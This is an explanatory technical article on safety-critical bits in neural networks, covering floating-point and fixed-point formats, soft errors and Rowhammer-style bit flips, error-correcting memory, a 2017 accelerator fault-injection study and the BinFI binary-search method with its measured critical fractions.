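# Safety-critical bits in machine learning models: what they are, how they are found, and how few of them matter

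## Bits, number formats and what makes a bit safety-critical

A safety-critical bit in a machine learning model is a bit whose flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, is enough on its own to make the system break a stated safety condition. For a network that steers a car, the condition may be a limit on the error in the steering angle; for one that reads traffic signs, it may be that the network never mistakes a stop sign for anything else. Computers store every number in a model as a row of bits, and occasionally a hardware fault or an attacker flips one. Most flips have no noticeable effect, but a few make a working model produce nonsense. Engineers want to know which bits are safety-critical because protecting every bit takes memory, energy and time that a car or a medical implant may not have to spare.

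Nearly all of this research concerns neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic. A network's weights are the numbers set by training, which the computer loads into memory and reuses for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for one input, such as a camera frame. A typical step multiplies each incoming activation x by a weight w and adds up the products. If a bit flip changes one weight by Δw, the sum changes by Δw × x, so the damage depends on both the size of the change to the weight and the activation it multiplies. A corrupted weight affects every input until the system reloads it, while a corrupted activation affects only one computation.

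### How a number becomes bits

Most models use floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and the remaining mantissa bits give the digits:

x = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

Here s is the sign bit, e is the exponent bits read as a whole number, and m is the mantissa bits, which follow a leading 1 that the format doesn't store because it is always there. The bias is a constant subtracted from e so that the format can represent negative powers of two. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits, 23 mantissa bits and a bias of 127. FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15. BF16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 but cuts the mantissa to 7 bits.

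In FP32, the value 0.5, or 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary), and its sign and mantissa bits are all 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the stored exponent to 254 (11111110) and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting memory, uses the same jump in BF16 to show what one flip can do. In FP16, the same flip changes the stored exponent from 14 to 30, and 0.5 becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

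Fixed-point and integer formats have no exponent. In a fixed-point format, the binary point stays in one place. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a study of how to find critical bits, used a 32-bit layout with 1 sign bit, 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits, so the top integer bit is worth 2²⁰. INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127, and the weight's value is that number times a scale shared by many weights. With a scale of 0.01, the value 0.5 is stored as 50. A model that stores its weights this way is called quantised.

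| Format | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit (or the top bit below the sign) | After a flip of the sign bit | After a flip of the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| BF16 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −0.5 | 0.5039 |
| FP16 | 32,768 | −0.5 | 0.5005 |
| Fixed point (1, 21, 10) | 1,048,576.5 | −0.5, or −2,097,151.5 in two's complement | 0.50098 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 1.14 | −0.78 | 0.51 |

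The unexpected entries in the sign column come from two's complement, the usual way to store signed integers, which gives the top bit a negative value. In INT8 that value is −128, so flipping the bit turns 50 into −78.

### Why the top exponent bit stands out

In an 8-bit exponent with a bias of 127, the top bit is worth 128. The stored exponent reaches 128 only if the number's magnitude is at least 2, so the top exponent bit is 0 for every smaller number. FP16 has the same boundary because its top exponent bit is worth 16 and its bias is 15.

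Trained weights mostly lie well below that boundary. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) found that FP32 weights are typically between −1 and 1. The study used electromagnetic pulses to disturb models running on embedded hardware. In one portion of ResNet18, an image classifier, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulses and from about −3.4 × 10³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ afterwards.

For almost any weight, then, flipping the top exponent bit changes it from 0 to 1 and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ in FP32 and BF16, or by 65,536 in FP16. A number from 1 up to 2 instead gets an exponent of all ones, which the formats reserve for infinity and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Zero is also an exception, because it becomes 2.

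In a small weight, only the top exponent bit can make the number large when flipped, which is one bit in 32 in FP32 and one in 16 in BF16 and FP16. As long as that bit stays 0, the number stays below 2 in size, whichever other bit flips. Flipping a lower exponent bit from 0 to 1 does enlarge the number within that limit; for example, flipping the lowest one turns 0.5 into 1. According to Ko and colleagues, a sign flip changes a number x by 2|x|, a mantissa flip changes it by at most half of |x|, and an exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it towards zero, an error of at most |x|.

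This arithmetic partly explains why researchers find so few critical bits in floating-point weights, but later layers may keep a huge value from affecting the output, and a sign change in the wrong weight may do harm. The arithmetic also applies poorly to activations, many of which exceed 2. Their top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it makes them tiny. For these activations, the dangerous flip is in the next exponent bit. The value 4, for example, has a 0 there, and flipping that bit in FP32 multiplies the value by 2⁶⁴.

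The choice of format alone can change how many bits are dangerous. FP16 cannot hold a finite number above 65,504, which limits the damage a flipped bit can do. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a fault-injection study of language models, attributes the greater fragility of BF16 to its wider exponent. In the fixed-point layout of Chen and colleagues, 11 of the 21 integer bits are worth more than 1,000 each, so flipping any one of them raises a value of 0.5 above 1,000, whereas only one bit in FP32 can do so.

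INT8 limits the change from any single bit flip to 128 steps of the scale, but the high bits still matter far more than the low ones. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each bit of a B-bit integer weight flips independently with probability p, the variance of the error is p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3, where (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is the sum of the squared values of the bits. The top bit contributes 4ᴮ⁻¹ to that sum, about three quarters of the total. The scales are another weak point, because quantised models usually keep them in floating point and a flip in a scale corrupts every weight that shares it.

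### Where flips come from and what error correction covers

Cosmic rays produce neutrons that strike chips at ground level. A strike can cause a current spike that flips a bit without damaging the circuit, which engineers call a soft error. Other flips come from the chip itself. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) lists variation in manufacturing and the surrounding environment among the causes that don't involve an attacker. Unlike a particle strike, a defective part can keep corrupting data after the system rewrites the correct values.

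Defects matter a lot in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. Ko and colleagues compare field data from two companies and report 35 errors per device per month in one generation of stacked memory, against 0.07 in ordinary server memory. The ratio of about 500 is rough because the machines and workloads differed. They also describe how one worn-out driver circuit can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits in a single read.

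People can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in the rows beside them. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out this attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. They produced up to eight flips and used such flips to cut the accuracy of machine learning models by as much as 80%.

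The standard protection is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that memory stores alongside the data and checks on every read. Graphics processors typically keep 16 check bits for every 256 data bits. The common scheme repairs any single flipped bit in that block and detects any two. When more than two bits flip, it detects about 99.6% of cases, according to Ko and colleagues. The rest become silent data corruption, a wrong result with no warning. When an error is detected but can't be repaired, the job usually has to stop and restart. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for a Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times.

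ECC also protects less well against deliberate attacks than against random bit flips. It stopped GPUHammer, but a later attack, GPUThor, overwhelms it by causing several flips at once, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computers. OSG repeats NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC but warns against treating it as a complete mitigation.

ECC protects memory, but usually not the flip-flops that briefly hold numbers during a calculation. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) inject faults into these flip-flops in *Thales* for that reason. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that ECC or a simpler check protects the memory while faults strike the arithmetic. In a server with ECC, a single flip in a stored weight rarely reaches the model, but small battery-powered devices may have no ECC. Critical weight bits are therefore mainly a concern on cheap hardware, or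 where an attack or a cluster of errors gets past ECC.

### A formal definition

Take a model M, a set of inputs X, and a failure test T that the intact model passes on those inputs. Let S be the set of bits under examination, and let M_b be the same model with bit b flipped and everything else unchanged. Bit b is critical if M_b fails T on X. The critical fraction is

(number of bits b in S for which M_b fails T on X) ÷ (number of bits in S).

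A critical bit is safety-critical when T expresses a safety condition. Chen and colleagues define safety-critical bits similarly, as bits whose corruption by a hardware fault results in a safety violation. In programmable chips, "critical bits" has another meaning, the configuration bits whose upset makes the design fail. Rajkumar and Öberg report in *Guided Fault Injection Strategy for Rapid Critical Bit Detection in Radiation-Prone SRAM-FPGA* that these are typically 5 to 10% of the configuration bits the design needs.

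The experimenter chooses M, X, T and S, so two careful studies of the same network can report very different fractions. The most obvious choice that matters is whether S contains weight bits or activation bits. A weight bit occupies one physical location, and flipping it changes the model for every input. An activation bit exists only while the model processes a given input, so S contains a new set of them for each input tested.

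Some cases fall between the two. A language model saves activations from text it has already processed, and the software that runs it may let several requests with the same opening text share one saved copy. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines flips in such copies with 2 to 32 requests running together. A flip affects every request that uses the copy but leaves the model's weights intact. Similarly, Tyagi and colleagues point out that if a flip-flop in a chip holds a weight for only four multiplications, a fault there corrupts four results, whereas the usual software experiment corrupts every result that depends on the weight.

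Whether a bit counts as critical also depends on the inputs tested. Suppose flipping one weight bit makes an image classifier mislabel a single picture out of 10,000. The bit is critical if T allows no new errors on the whole set, but not if T only requires accuracy to stay within ten percentage points of the original. An experiment on ten of the pictures would almost certainly miss the error. When T allows no new errors, adding inputs can only make more weight bits critical, so a count from a few inputs is a lower limit. This is not guaranteed when T is based on average accuracy.

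The share of bits counted as critical can depend heavily on how severe an error must be to count as a failure, even within one experiment. Chen and colleagues flipped fixed-point activation bits in a steering network developed by NVIDIA. They found 52.9% of the bits critical when failure meant a steering error above 5 degrees, and 40.9% when it meant one above 60 degrees. For image classifiers, they counted any wrong label as a failure. Neither test shows that a car would have hit something. Establishing that would require experiments on a whole vehicle.

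Lastly, the definition considers only one bit flip at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because soft errors are rare compared with the running time of a program, and because earlier work on ordinary programs found similar failure rates for single and multiple flips. The assumption fits particle strikes better than the 32-bit memory faults above. Many experiments instead flip every bit with some small probability, so a failure does not show which bit caused it. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) did this to OPT-125M, a small language model with INT8 weights, at a rate of three flips per 10,000 bits. In 26 of 500 trials, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. Each trial could contain many flips, so a separate search was needed to find single bits that cause the collapse alone. The paper calls these bits "single points of failure", and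 they fit the definition of critical bits used here.

### Counting critical bits and counting flips

Reports of attacks often give the size of a set of bit flips that together make the model fail, which is different from the number of critical bits. Let k be the size of the smallest set of bits that makes the model fail T when all of them flip at once. If the model has any critical bits, k is 1, however many it has. If it has none, k is 2 or more and the critical fraction is zero, even though the model can still be attacked by flipping several bits together. An attack that succeeds with 20 flips shows only that k is at most 20. The model might have no critical bits, or thousands that the attacker did not look for.

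*SBFA* (2025), an attack on language models, reports how many flips the attack needed and, separately, how many bits each push accuracy below a threshold when flipped alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, it found 15 such bits in the BF16 version of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, and 3 in the INT8 version. One flip is enough in either version, so quantisation gave no protection by the first measure, although it left the attack fewer bits to find. The counts are lower limits, because nobody can run the exam once for each of some 64 billion bits.

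### The older idea from processor design

Processor designers faced the same question before neural networks were common. In the early 2000s they defined the architectural vulnerability factor of a processor part as the probability that a fault in it causes a visible error in a program's output. The branch predictor, which guesses the next instructions to save time, has a factor of zero, because a wrong guess slows the program but never changes its result. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, has a factor close to 100%. Most parts fall in between, since a bit may matter at one moment but not after the program has read its value for the last time. Multiplying the factor by the rate of raw faults gives the rate of errors that users would see, so designers can add protection where that rate is high.

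Tyagi and colleagues adapted the idea to neural-network chips, which required two changes. The original version scores each bit in each clock cycle as 0 or 1, depending on whether a flip there would spoil the result. A network's quality is a percentage over many inputs, so they replaced this score with A(j), a value between 0 and 1 that gives the accuracy remaining after a flip at fault site j. They also weighted each site by p(j), the probability that a fault lands on it, and summed the products p(j) × A(j).

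In simulations of two small digit-recognition networks, faults reached the values in the last layer about a hundred times less often than those in earlier layers, because layers that take longer to compute keep their values in the hardware for longer. The critical fraction weights every bit equally. Since faults inside a chip don't land evenly, the chance that a random fault does harm need not be one in ten when a tenth of a network's bits are critical.

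## Which bits matter inside a neural-network chip: the 2017 accelerator study

Neural networks in cars and cameras often run on accelerators, chips designed mainly to multiply and add. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues were among the first to measure how often a bit flip inside such a chip changes a network's answer, and how this depends on the bit's position. They concluded that only high-order bits are vulnerable, which fits most but not all of their results.

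The team tested four image classifiers. AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN sort photographs into 1,000 classes, while ConvNet, a much smaller network, sorts tiny images into 10. The team had no access to the design files of a real accelerator, so they modified a software simulator and matched each line of the simulator's code to a hardware component. The simulated chip has an array of processing engines, each with a multiplier and an adder. Latches hold numbers briefly between arithmetic steps, and buffers, which are larger memories, store numbers for reuse.

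In each run, the simulator flipped one random bit. The team made 3,000 runs for every latch in the arithmetic circuit and 3,000 for every type of buffer. They left out control circuits, logic gates that store nothing, and main memory. A run counted as a failure if the network's top label differed from the one it gave without the fault, even if the original label was wrong. Because the flips were random, the share of runs that failed estimates the critical fraction, averaged over the images tested.

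### Failure by bit position

In NiN running in FP32 and FP16, bit flips changed the label only when they hit the high exponent bits. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, as expected, because most values lie near zero.

Even flips in the dangerous positions were often harmless. AlexNet in FP32 failed in 0.38% of runs. If the flips were spread evenly over the 32 bit positions, no position can have caused a failure in more than about 12% of its flips (32 × 0.38%). Two ordinary steps in the network remove many errors. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, which removes large negative errors, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area of the image. In AlexNet with FP16, these steps erased 84% of faults on average before the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the faults that reached that layer changed the label.

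The size of an error mattered more than the number of activations it reached. Li and colleagues recorded the normal range of values in each layer. In AlexNet, this range runs from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. In the FP16 version, 80% of the corrupted values that changed the label lay outside the normal range for their layer, compared with under 10% of the harmless ones.

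### Spare range creates critical bits

Two of the number formats in the study are 32-bit fixed point and differ only in the position of the binary point. The wide format has 21 integer bits and covers about ±2.1 million, while the narrow format has 5 and covers ±32. The bit just below the sign is therefore worth about a million in the wide format and 16 in the narrow one. Flipping that bit in CaffeNet changed the label in 26.65% of runs with the wide format and 0.22% with the narrow one. Over all bit positions, AlexNet failed in 7.19% of runs with the wide format and about 0.03% with the narrow one.

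Many of the wide format's integer bits represent magnitudes that the network never reaches in normal use, so flipping any of them moves a value far outside its normal range. Li and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a format with just enough range for the network.

The narrow format, however, has too little range for CaffeNet. The network's first-layer values normally run from about −870 to 609, and the format clips anything beyond ±32 to that limit. The team compared each faulty run with a fault-free run in the same format, so their failure rates do not show how much this clipping reduces accuracy.

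ConvNet is the main exception to the rule about high-order bits. In a 16-bit fixed-point format with 1 sign bit, 5 integer bits and 10 fraction bits, flips in the chip's main buffer changed the label ConvNet gave in 69.7% of runs. If the flips were spread evenly across the 16 bits, 37.5% of them hit the sign or integer bits. Even if all of those changed the label, at least half of the flips in the fraction bits must have changed it too.

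ConvNet's first-layer values lie between about −1.5 and 1.4, so a flip in the upper fraction bits is a large change relative to that range. The network also has few layers in which an error could fade, and only 10 labels to choose from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small disturbances can change its ranking of labels. They still report that the bit-position pattern, which they measured in the arithmetic circuits, holds for all four networks.

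### Layers and normalisation

AlexNet and CaffeNet rarely failed when a fault struck either of their first two layers. Both layers end with local response normalisation, which rescales each activation using its neighbours and so shrinks values that are far too large. To check whether normalisation was the reason, the team injected faults into the first layer and measured how far the activations in each later layer were from their correct values. The distance fell sharply after normalisation in AlexNet and CaffeNet but stayed fairly level in NiN and ConvNet, which lack this step.

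Faults were more harmful in the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet. Every output of such a layer depends on every input, so an error in one input spreads to all the outputs. These layers also directly determine the ranking of the labels.

Normalisation can also make the effect of a bit flip worse. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, flipped high bits in the results of matrix multiplications in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The parts that feed into a normalisation layer were the most sensitive. Normalisation in these models uses statistics of a whole set of activations, such as their mean and spread, so a single huge value distorts all the others. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found normalisation layers comparatively robust, but that result concerns faults inside the layer, not errors that arrive from the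 layer before.

### Why buffers matter more than arithmetic circuits

The arithmetic circuit reads a faulty latch only once. A buffer holds a number for repeated use, so a flip there corrupts every calculation that reads the number before the chip replaces it. In *FIdelity* (2020), He, Balaprakash and Li defined the "reuse factor" of a flip as the largest number of a layer's outputs that it can corrupt. The factor is 1 for a circuit that holds a finished output. For a weight on its way into on-chip memory, it can equal the number of outputs in the layer that use that weight.

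To study buffers, Li and colleagues modelled Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, and scaled it up to a newer manufacturing process. They calculated the failure rate of each part as

FIT = raw fault rate per megabit × size in megabits × probability that a flip changes the label.

The study used a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated from measurements on an older process. The main buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. For ConvNet, this gives 20.49 × 6.125 × 0.697 ≈ 87.5 FIT. At that rate, one chip would fail about once in 11 million hours, and a million chips running at once would produce a failure roughly every 11 hours.

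The table below shows the team's results for the 16-bit fixed-point format. Each cell gives the probability that a bit flip changes the label, then the failure rate in FIT.

| Part of the chip | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main buffer | 69.7% / 87.5 | 0.16% / 0.20 | 0.07% / 0.09 | 0.03% / 0.04 |
| Weight memories | 66.4% / 62.7 | 3.17% / 3.00 | 2.87% / 2.71 | 4.13% / 3.90 |
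| Image registers | 70.9% / 3.6 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 28.0% / 2.8 | 0.06% / 0.006 | 0.17% / 0.02 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Total FIT | 156.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The arithmetic circuits contributed far less. In the same format, their rate was 0.84 FIT for ConvNet and 0.002 FIT for AlexNet.

The figures for the weight memories correspond to about 590 kilobytes in total, but the paper's list of chip parameters gives 3.52 kilobytes for each of 1,344 engines, which is eight times as much. With the larger total, every network would exceed 20 FIT. The smaller total is more plausible because the researchers later explained that they had kept the chip's area constant when scaling up the design.

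### The 10 FIT limit

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives its targets for random hardware failures as 10 FIT at the strictest level, ASIL D, and 100 FIT at the two levels below. Li and colleagues apply the 10 FIT limit to the whole chip that contains the accelerator. With ConvNet, the failure rate of the buffers alone is almost sixteen times that limit. The other three networks stay below 10 FIT, but the accelerator is only one part of the chip, so it is allowed only part of the total. All four networks exceed the accelerator's share, which He and colleagues put below 0.2 FIT.

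The comparison is stricter than the standard in one respect, because the standard's target covers only hardware failures that violate a safety goal, and many changed labels would not violate one. A car that mistakes a truck for a bird might not brake, but one that mistakes it for a bus probably still would.

Later work on other chips found similar problems. He and colleagues calculated a failure rate of more than 9.5 FIT for the unprotected flip-flops in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) worked from the actual design of a commercial chip and injected more than two million faults for each of three networks. The chip exceeded its share of the ASIL D limit in all four of its configurations. The data-flow controller and the weight decoder were the blocks most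 prone to causing errors. The 2017 experiment left out control circuits, so it probably underestimated the failure rate of a complete accelerator.

### Hardening only the vulnerable latches

If a few bit positions cause most of the failures, a designer can strengthen just the latches that hold those bits. Li and colleagues considered three hardened designs:

- Strike suppression makes a latch 15% larger and cuts its failures by a factor of 6.3.
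- A redundant design doubles the area and cuts failures by a factor of 37.
- Triplication takes 3.5 times the area and cuts failures by a factor of a million.

Triplicating every latch would add 250% to their total area. The team instead used a mathematical model to find the mix of protections that added the least area for AlexNet, with the strongest protection on the most sensitive bits. The model predicted 100 times fewer failures for about 20% more latch area in FP16, and about 25% more in 16-bit fixed point. For a reduction that large, the latches left unprotected must cause less than 1% of the original failures.

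The 20% refers to the area of the latches, not the whole chip. Hardening the latches doesn't protect the buffers, where most of the failures arise, so it is useful mainly once something else protects the buffers. ECC can do that for large memories, but its overhead is proportionally higher for small ones.

### What has held up

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, repeats the main findings about high-order bits and numeric range. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) supports the finding on bit position. In its tests of three image classifiers in FP32, mantissa flips changed no labels. In one of the classifiers, ResNet-50, the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of the failures from weight flips and 96.1%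 of those from activation flips. This evidence is not fully independent, since one researcher worked on both this study and the 2017 one. Unlike the 2017 study, it also found that some sign flips in activations changed the label.

The assumption that a fault flips one random bit fits defective hardware less well. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor. About half of the corrupted values became zero. Among the ordinary bit-flip errors, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. For defects of this kind, an experiment that flips one bit at a time, with every bit equally likely, hits the dangerous exponent bits too often and misses errors that involve several bits. Particle strikes, the subject of the 2017 study, may behave differently.

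The retrospective also collects failure probabilities from later studies, nearly all between 0.1% and 1.6%, and concludes that image networks are naturally very resilient. The list omits ConvNet, the most fragile network in the original experiment. It gives a failure probability of 0.12% for NVIDIA's steering network and cites Chen and colleagues, who found about half of that network's activation bits critical under their strictest test. Li and colleagues do not explain why the two figures differ.

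## BinFI: finding critical activation bits by binary search

Flipping random bits measures how often a network fails, but a designer who wants to protect particular bits needs to know which flips cause the failures. Chen and colleagues described this in 2019 as the problem of identifying the "safety-critical bits" in a machine learning program. The only method they knew for finding all of them was exhaustive fault injection, which runs the program once for every bit. Their tool, BinFI (short for binary fault injection), flips about a fifth of the bits and infers which of the others are critical from the rule that a larger error usually does more harm.

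### The faults BinFI simulates

BinFI runs a trained network on one input and flips one bit in the output of one operator. An operator is a single step of the program, such as a convolution, an addition or a ReLU, and its output is a set of activations. The flip represents a soft error in the processor's arithmetic circuits. Chen and colleagues assume the weights are safe in protected memory, so BinFI leaves them unchanged. They also exclude faults in the control logic, because it takes up little of the chip, and faults during training, because training usually happens once, whereas a car runs its network hundreds of thousands of times.

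Injecting faults at operator outputs was a practical choice. BinFI extends TensorFI, a fault injector for programs written with Google's TensorFlow software. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues explain in *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* that TensorFlow's operators run as compiled code tuned to each type of processor, so changing that code would tie TensorFI to one platform. TensorFI instead builds a second copy of the program in which every operator can corrupt its own result.

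A BinFI experiment starts only after an error has reached the software. Many particle strikes never produce such an error, so a critical fraction measured with BinFI is not the probability that a strike causes a failure.

### Why a larger error usually does more harm

A function is monotonic if its output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its input rises; it may also stay level. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to errors. Let x be the change that a flip makes to an activation, and let EP(x) be the change that results in the network's output (EP stands for error propagation). If EP is monotonic, then for two flips that push the activation in the same direction,

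|EP(x)| ≥ |EP(y)| whenever |x| > |y|.

Most steps in an image network have this property on their own. A convolution multiplies each activation by a fixed weight w, so an error x becomes wx, which grows in proportion to x. Raising an input to ReLU or max pooling never lowers the output. Average pooling adds up its inputs and divides by a constant. After training, batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, multiplies by one constant and adds another. Softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, has a slope of f(1 − f) for a probability f, which is always positive.

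If the whole network were linear, the rule would also hold exactly for changes of label. Each score would change in proportion to x, so if an error put another label's score above the correct label's, every larger error in the same direction would do the same. Each activation would therefore have one threshold for increases and one for decreases.

Real networks depart from this because one activation feeds many later sums, some through positive weights and some through negative ones, and the paths later meet again. Chen and colleagues give the example

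EP(x) = 2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0).

An error of 2 cancels itself out, since 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. An error of 0.5 is too small to get through the first path, so it changes the output by −0.5 and does more damage than the larger error. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, create parallel paths of this kind. Chen and colleagues call such networks "approximately monotonic" and argue that most such reversals involve errors too small to change the network's answer.

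### The search, step by step

BinFI handles each activation separately. It sorts the activation's bits into two lists, the 0s and the 1s, each ordered from the highest bit to the lowest. In a positive fixed-point number, flipping a 0 raises the value and flipping a 1 lowers it, and these changes can have quite different effects.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored image. An error that increases the distance to the correct match may leave another stored image closer and so change the label, but an error that reduces that distance cannot.

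In each list, BinFI flips the middle bit and runs the network. If the network fails, BinFI marks all the higher bits in the list as critical and moves to the lower half. If the network gives an acceptable answer, BinFI marks all the lower bits as harmless and moves to the upper half. It repeats this until it finds the boundary between harmless and critical bits.

The study's 32-bit fixed-point format has a sign bit, 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits. In this format, an activation of 5.25 has 1s in the bits worth 4, 1 and 0.25, and 0s in the other 28 bits below the sign. Suppose the network fails whenever this activation rises by more than 1,000, and lowering it by 4 or less does no harm. The search then runs as follows.

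| Run | Bit flipped | New value | Result | Bits still undecided in that list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0-bit worth 128 | 133.25 | harmless | 256 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 0-bit worth 16,384 | 16,389.25 | failure | 256 to 8,192 |
| 3 | 0-bit worth 2,048 | 2,053.25 | failure | 256, 512 and 1,024 |
| 4 | 0-bit worth 512 | 517.25 | harmless | 1,024 |
| 5 | 0-bit worth 1,024 | 1,029.25 | failure | none |
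| 6 | 1-bit worth 1 | 4.25 | harmless | 4 |
| 7 | 1-bit worth 4 | 1.25 | harmless | none |

Seven runs settle all 31 bits. Eleven of them are critical, those worth 1,024 or more, although BinFI flipped only three of the eleven.

If the network breaks the rule, a lower bit can be critical while a higher one is harmless. If BinFI tests the higher bit first, it may never test the lower one, which reduces recall. If it tests the lower bit first, it may mark the higher one as critical, which reduces precision.

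### Tests against exhaustive injection

Chen and colleagues tested eight models and used exhaustive injection to obtain the correct answer for each. Four were simple: a two-layer network and LeNet-4 for reading handwritten digits, AlexNet for classifying small photographs, and a nearest-neighbour program for predicting whether patients survive. The other four were related to driving. NVIDIA's Dave and a model from Comma.ai steer a car from camera images, VGG11 classified German traffic signs, and VGG16 classified photographs of vehicles.

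Across the driving-related models, average recall was 99.56% and average precision was 99.63%, with each steering model counted three times, once for each of the three limits tested on its steering error. The lowest recall was 98.71%. Among the simple models, recall was 100% for the two-layer network and the nearest-neighbour program, where the rule holds exactly. It was 99.84% for LeNet-4 and 99.61% for AlexNet.

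At the 5-degree limit, BinFI missed 0.44% of Dave's critical bits, which is still about 10,000 bits over ten camera frames. Chen and colleagues consider such misses acceptable because soft errors are rare and not every flip of a critical bit would cause an accident.

The search took about 20% as many runs as exhaustive injection. For AlexNet it needed 217,562 runs instead of 1,111,970, or roughly six per activation instead of 31. The reduction is larger for wider number formats, because doubling the length of a list adds only about one step to a binary search. On VGG11, BinFI needed 28% as many runs as exhaustive injection with 16-bit values, 17% with 32-bit values and 10% with 64-bit values.

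BinFI reduces the number of runs per activation but still has to test every activation. One operator in VGG16 outputs more than three million values, and Chen and colleagues estimate that exhaustive injection there would take over 276,525 hours, or more than 31 years, for a single image. At a fifth of that time, BinFI would still take more than six years.

This cost limited the experiments in three ways:

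- The team used only ten inputs per model, all of which the network handled correctly without a fault.
- In the four driving-related models they tested one operator of each type, for example one convolution out of several.
- In VGG16 they tested only the first 100 values of each chosen operator.

The team cannot have included Dave's first convolution layer among the operators they chose to test. They tested 13,836 activations per frame, and that layer alone outputs 72,912 values in NVIDIA's published design (24 maps of 31 by 98). The 2017 accelerator study found that the last layers of a network tend to be the most vulnerable, so the critical fraction of the whole network could be lower than the one reported.

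### Critical fractions from 9% to 53%

The exhaustive runs also give the critical fraction for each driving-related test. The counts below cover all ten inputs.

| Network and failure test | Critical bits | Bits tested | Critical fraction | BinFI's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave, steering error above 5° | 2,267,185 | 4,289,160 | 52.86% | 99.56% |
| Dave, above 30° | 2,092,200 | 4,289,160 | 48.78% | 99.84% |
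| Dave, above 60° | 1,754,487 | 4,289,160 | 40.91% | 99.85% |
| Comma.ai, above 5° | 3,352,848 | 8,144,320 | 41.17% | 99.71% |
| Comma.ai, above 30° | 2,679,756 | 8,144,320 | 32.90% | 98.71% |
| Comma.ai, above 60° | 2,217,353 | 8,144,320 | 27.23% | 99.99% |
| VGG11, any wrong traffic sign | 808,999 | 4,483,840 | 18.04% | 99.99% |
| VGG16, any wrong label | 16,919 | 186,000 | 9.10% | 98.86% |

Chen and colleagues report 41.71% for Comma.ai at 5 degrees, but their counts give 41.17%, so they probably swapped two digits. Every total is a multiple of 31, which suggests that they didn't flip the sign bit. Including it would change Dave's 52.86% to between 51.2% and 54.3%.

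None of these fractions is small, largely because of the number format. For Dave at 5 degrees, about 16 of the 31 bits in an activation are critical on average. Most of the format's integer bits provide range that the network doesn't need, the same problem that made the wide format so fragile in the 2017 accelerator study. The same network would probably have a much lower critical fraction in floating point, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure it.

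The format also helps explain why the fraction of critical bits falls so slowly as the test becomes more lenient. Each bit is worth twice the one below it, so if the steering error were proportional to the size of the flip, raising the limit twelvefold, from 5 to 60 degrees, would make about log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 more bits per activation harmless, or 11.6% of the 31. The measured falls are 12.0 percentage points for Dave and 13.9 for Comma.ai. Proportionality is only a rough guide, however, because most of the fall would then come before 30 degrees, and in Dave most of it comes after.

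The failure test is also strict. A single wrong answer is enough to make a bit critical for the input being tested. In VGG11, mistaking one speed limit for another counts as much as missing a stop sign. Steering models are more sensitive than classifiers because they output a number. A moderate error can change the steering angle, whereas a classifier still gives the right label unless another class scores higher.

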